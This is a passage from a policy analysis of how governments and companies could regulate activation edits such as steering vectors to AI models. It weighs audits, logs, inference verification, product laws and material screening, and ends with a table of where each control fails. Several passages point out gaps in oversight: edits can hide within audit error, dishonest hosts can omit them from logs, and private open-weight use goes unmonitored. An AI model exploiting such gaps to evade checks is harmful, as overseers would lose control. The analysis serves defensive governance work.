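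The more ambitious plans combine hardware records with reruns. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device on the data centre's connections that fingerprints and timestamps everything that goes in or out. The operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. If the operator had left a steering vector out of its declaration, a rerun should give different answers. Rival countries would first have to agree on a data centre that both trust to do the reruns, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

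### Rules on companies

A regulator could regulate the company instead of the model, which would avoid the need to define a modified model. Goemans and colleagues describe rules on internal reporting, safety committees and extra reviews before risky releases. Stricter versions also require registration or a licence. A rule requiring staff to get approval before substantially raising a model's capabilities would cover both activation edits and new training runs.

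Outside auditors could check whether staff follow such rules. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of that month, under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, and will probably determine whether the auditors look for activation edits. The auditors could ask who can add a vector to a model in use, whether the company records it, and whether anyone tested the result.

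Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much more detailed record to verify a slowdown in capabilities research. Companies would log all their computing work, including the person responsible, the chips, the time and, where relevant, the model. They would also keep transcripts of most model use, except for customers with a no-retention agreement. An outside auditor would check the published totals. Dean and Larsen think auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

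An activation edit could go unnoticed within that 6%, since one chip can extract a vector in less than a minute. The log would help only if it had a field that named such edits, which would be easy to add.

Rules for companies also have drawbacks. Goemans and colleagues warn that licences may protect established companies from competition, that compliance can turn into paperwork, and that such rules don't work well for open-weight models.

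### Rules on finished systems

Many laws already apply to what a product does, whatever technique its makers used. Goemans and colleagues mention product liability, data protection, consumer protection and rules for particular industries. Camargo adds the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause the kind of harm the law describes. A company that steers a chatbot to manipulate its users is not exempt from this ban just because the weights are unchanged.

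These laws fit activation edits well, because they have no compute threshold and don't distinguish weights from activations. Their weakness is that liability usually comes after someone has been hurt, which is tolerable when the harm is a bad loan decision but not when it is a pandemic.

Goemans and colleagues would therefore place some safety duties in advance on companies whose finished systems are much more capable than the models they build on. Such a company would test its own product and add safeguards, much as model developers do. Most products, such as language-learning apps, would be exempt. A regulator would still have to find the few dangerous systems among a very large number of harmless ones.

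### A broader definition of modification

Lawmakers could instead define a modification by its effect, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did. This would close the gap in the wording, but it would also cover many harmless changes, since a good prompt can raise a model's score more than a steering vector does.

The cost depends on what a developer must do for each modification. Suppose the developer has to run a 1,000-question automated test, with 10,000 tokens per answer. At $3 per million tokens, each test costs $30. A researcher who tried 110 combinations of layer and strength, as Hundia and colleagues did for each behaviour, would pay $3,300, not counting the work of filing 110 reports. A company can easily afford this, but it is a lot for a student. Tests that need biologists or security experts would cost far more.

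A sensible definition would probably cover a change only if it materially raised a dangerous capability and the person responsible offered the modified model to others. Research and private experiments would be exempt. The developer of the original model could test common kinds of edits once, so small companies using them would not have to repeat the tests. Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites Williams and colleagues, who similarly argue that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating those who build on their models.

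This definition applies only once someone knows that an edit is dangerous, which gives people a reason not to test edits. A duty to investigate after a credible warning would reduce that problem. The exemption for private use would also cover dangerous users, but someone planning an attack would be unlikely to report a steering vector even if required to.

### What remains for private use

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no host to keep logs, no auditor to rerun answers and no company rules to follow. Nearly all the controls in this section depend on at least one of these. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi proposes only that developers disclose the relevant settings in the published model description, which would inform honest users but not restrain anyone else.

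Before releasing a model, the developer can test edited versions and filter the training data. After release, society has to catch the harm when someone uses the model's output. Nobody can monitor the text a model produces on a private computer, but email providers can filter fraudulent messages, and companies can watch their networks for attacks. These defences work the same way whether the attacker used an activation edit, a fine-tuned model or no AI at all.

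For biological weapons, Goemans and colleagues point to the suppliers of physical materials. The US government's AI Action Plan says researchers with federal funding must order synthetic DNA and RNA from companies that screen their customers and orders properly. A steering vector may help someone design a dangerous sequence, but it can't produce the physical DNA or RNA. Screening has to cover buyers without federal funding too, or an attacker can order from a company that doesn't screen.

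Societal resilience is the broader effort to limit damage and recover from it. A programme at the UK's AI Security Institute studies, among other things, whether AI agents could destabilise financial markets. Such work is slow and expensive and cannot prevent every attack, but it does not require anyone to discover how an attacker changed a model.

The table shows what each control would cover if governments or companies adopted it and applied it competently. "Covers" means the control would usually prevent or reveal a dangerous activation edit, or make someone responsible for it.

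| Control | Ordinary hosted model | Host that offers steering | Open-weight model run privately | Closed model inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests with edits | Partly covers: warns the host but does not detect later edits | Partly covers: customers may find better vectors | Partly covers: can stop a release but not recall copies | Partly covers: finds only what testers try |
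| Data filtering | Partly covers: removes facts better than skills | Partly covers: same reason | Partly covers: fine-tuning or a donor can restore facts | Partly covers: staff may have unfiltered models |
| Weight security | Partly covers: keeps outsiders out, but staff can edit | Misses: customers edit with permission | Misses: the weights are public | Partly covers: limits staff access |
| Inference verification | Covers: reruns of real requests reveal most undeclared edits | Partly covers: confirms the vector but not its safety | Misses: nobody else sees the run | Partly covers: internal runs must be in the sample |
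| Hardware monitoring | Partly covers: may reveal a live donor but not a vector | Partly covers: same reason | Misses: no operator is watching | Partly covers: may reveal a live donor |
| Customer checks and limits on editing | Partly covers: stops customers but not staff | Covers: identifies and limits editors | Misses: there is no host | Partly covers: approved staff can still misuse access |
| Logs and declared configuration | Partly covers: a dishonest host can omit an edit | Covers: links each vector to a customer | Misses: nobody has to keep a log | Partly covers: depends on honest internal records |
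| Company rules and outside auditors | Partly covers: small hosts may be exempt | Partly covers: same reason | Misses: no company is involved | Covers: auditors can inspect staff edits |
| Rules on finished systems | Covers: the host answers for the product | Partly covers: host and customer may share the blame | Partly covers: applies if the user offers a product | Partly covers: internal use may be exempt |
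| Broad definition of modification | Covers: the amount of compute does not matter | Partly covers: responsibility may be unclear | Misses: private use is exempt or invisible | Partly covers: the law must include internal use |
| Monitoring of outputs | Partly covers: some harmful answers look harmless | Partly covers: same reason | Partly covers: works only when output reaches others | Partly covers: staff may bypass filters |
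| Safeguards on materials and societal resilience | Partly covers: limits some harms, however they arose | Partly covers: same reason | Partly covers: same reason | Partly covers: same reason |
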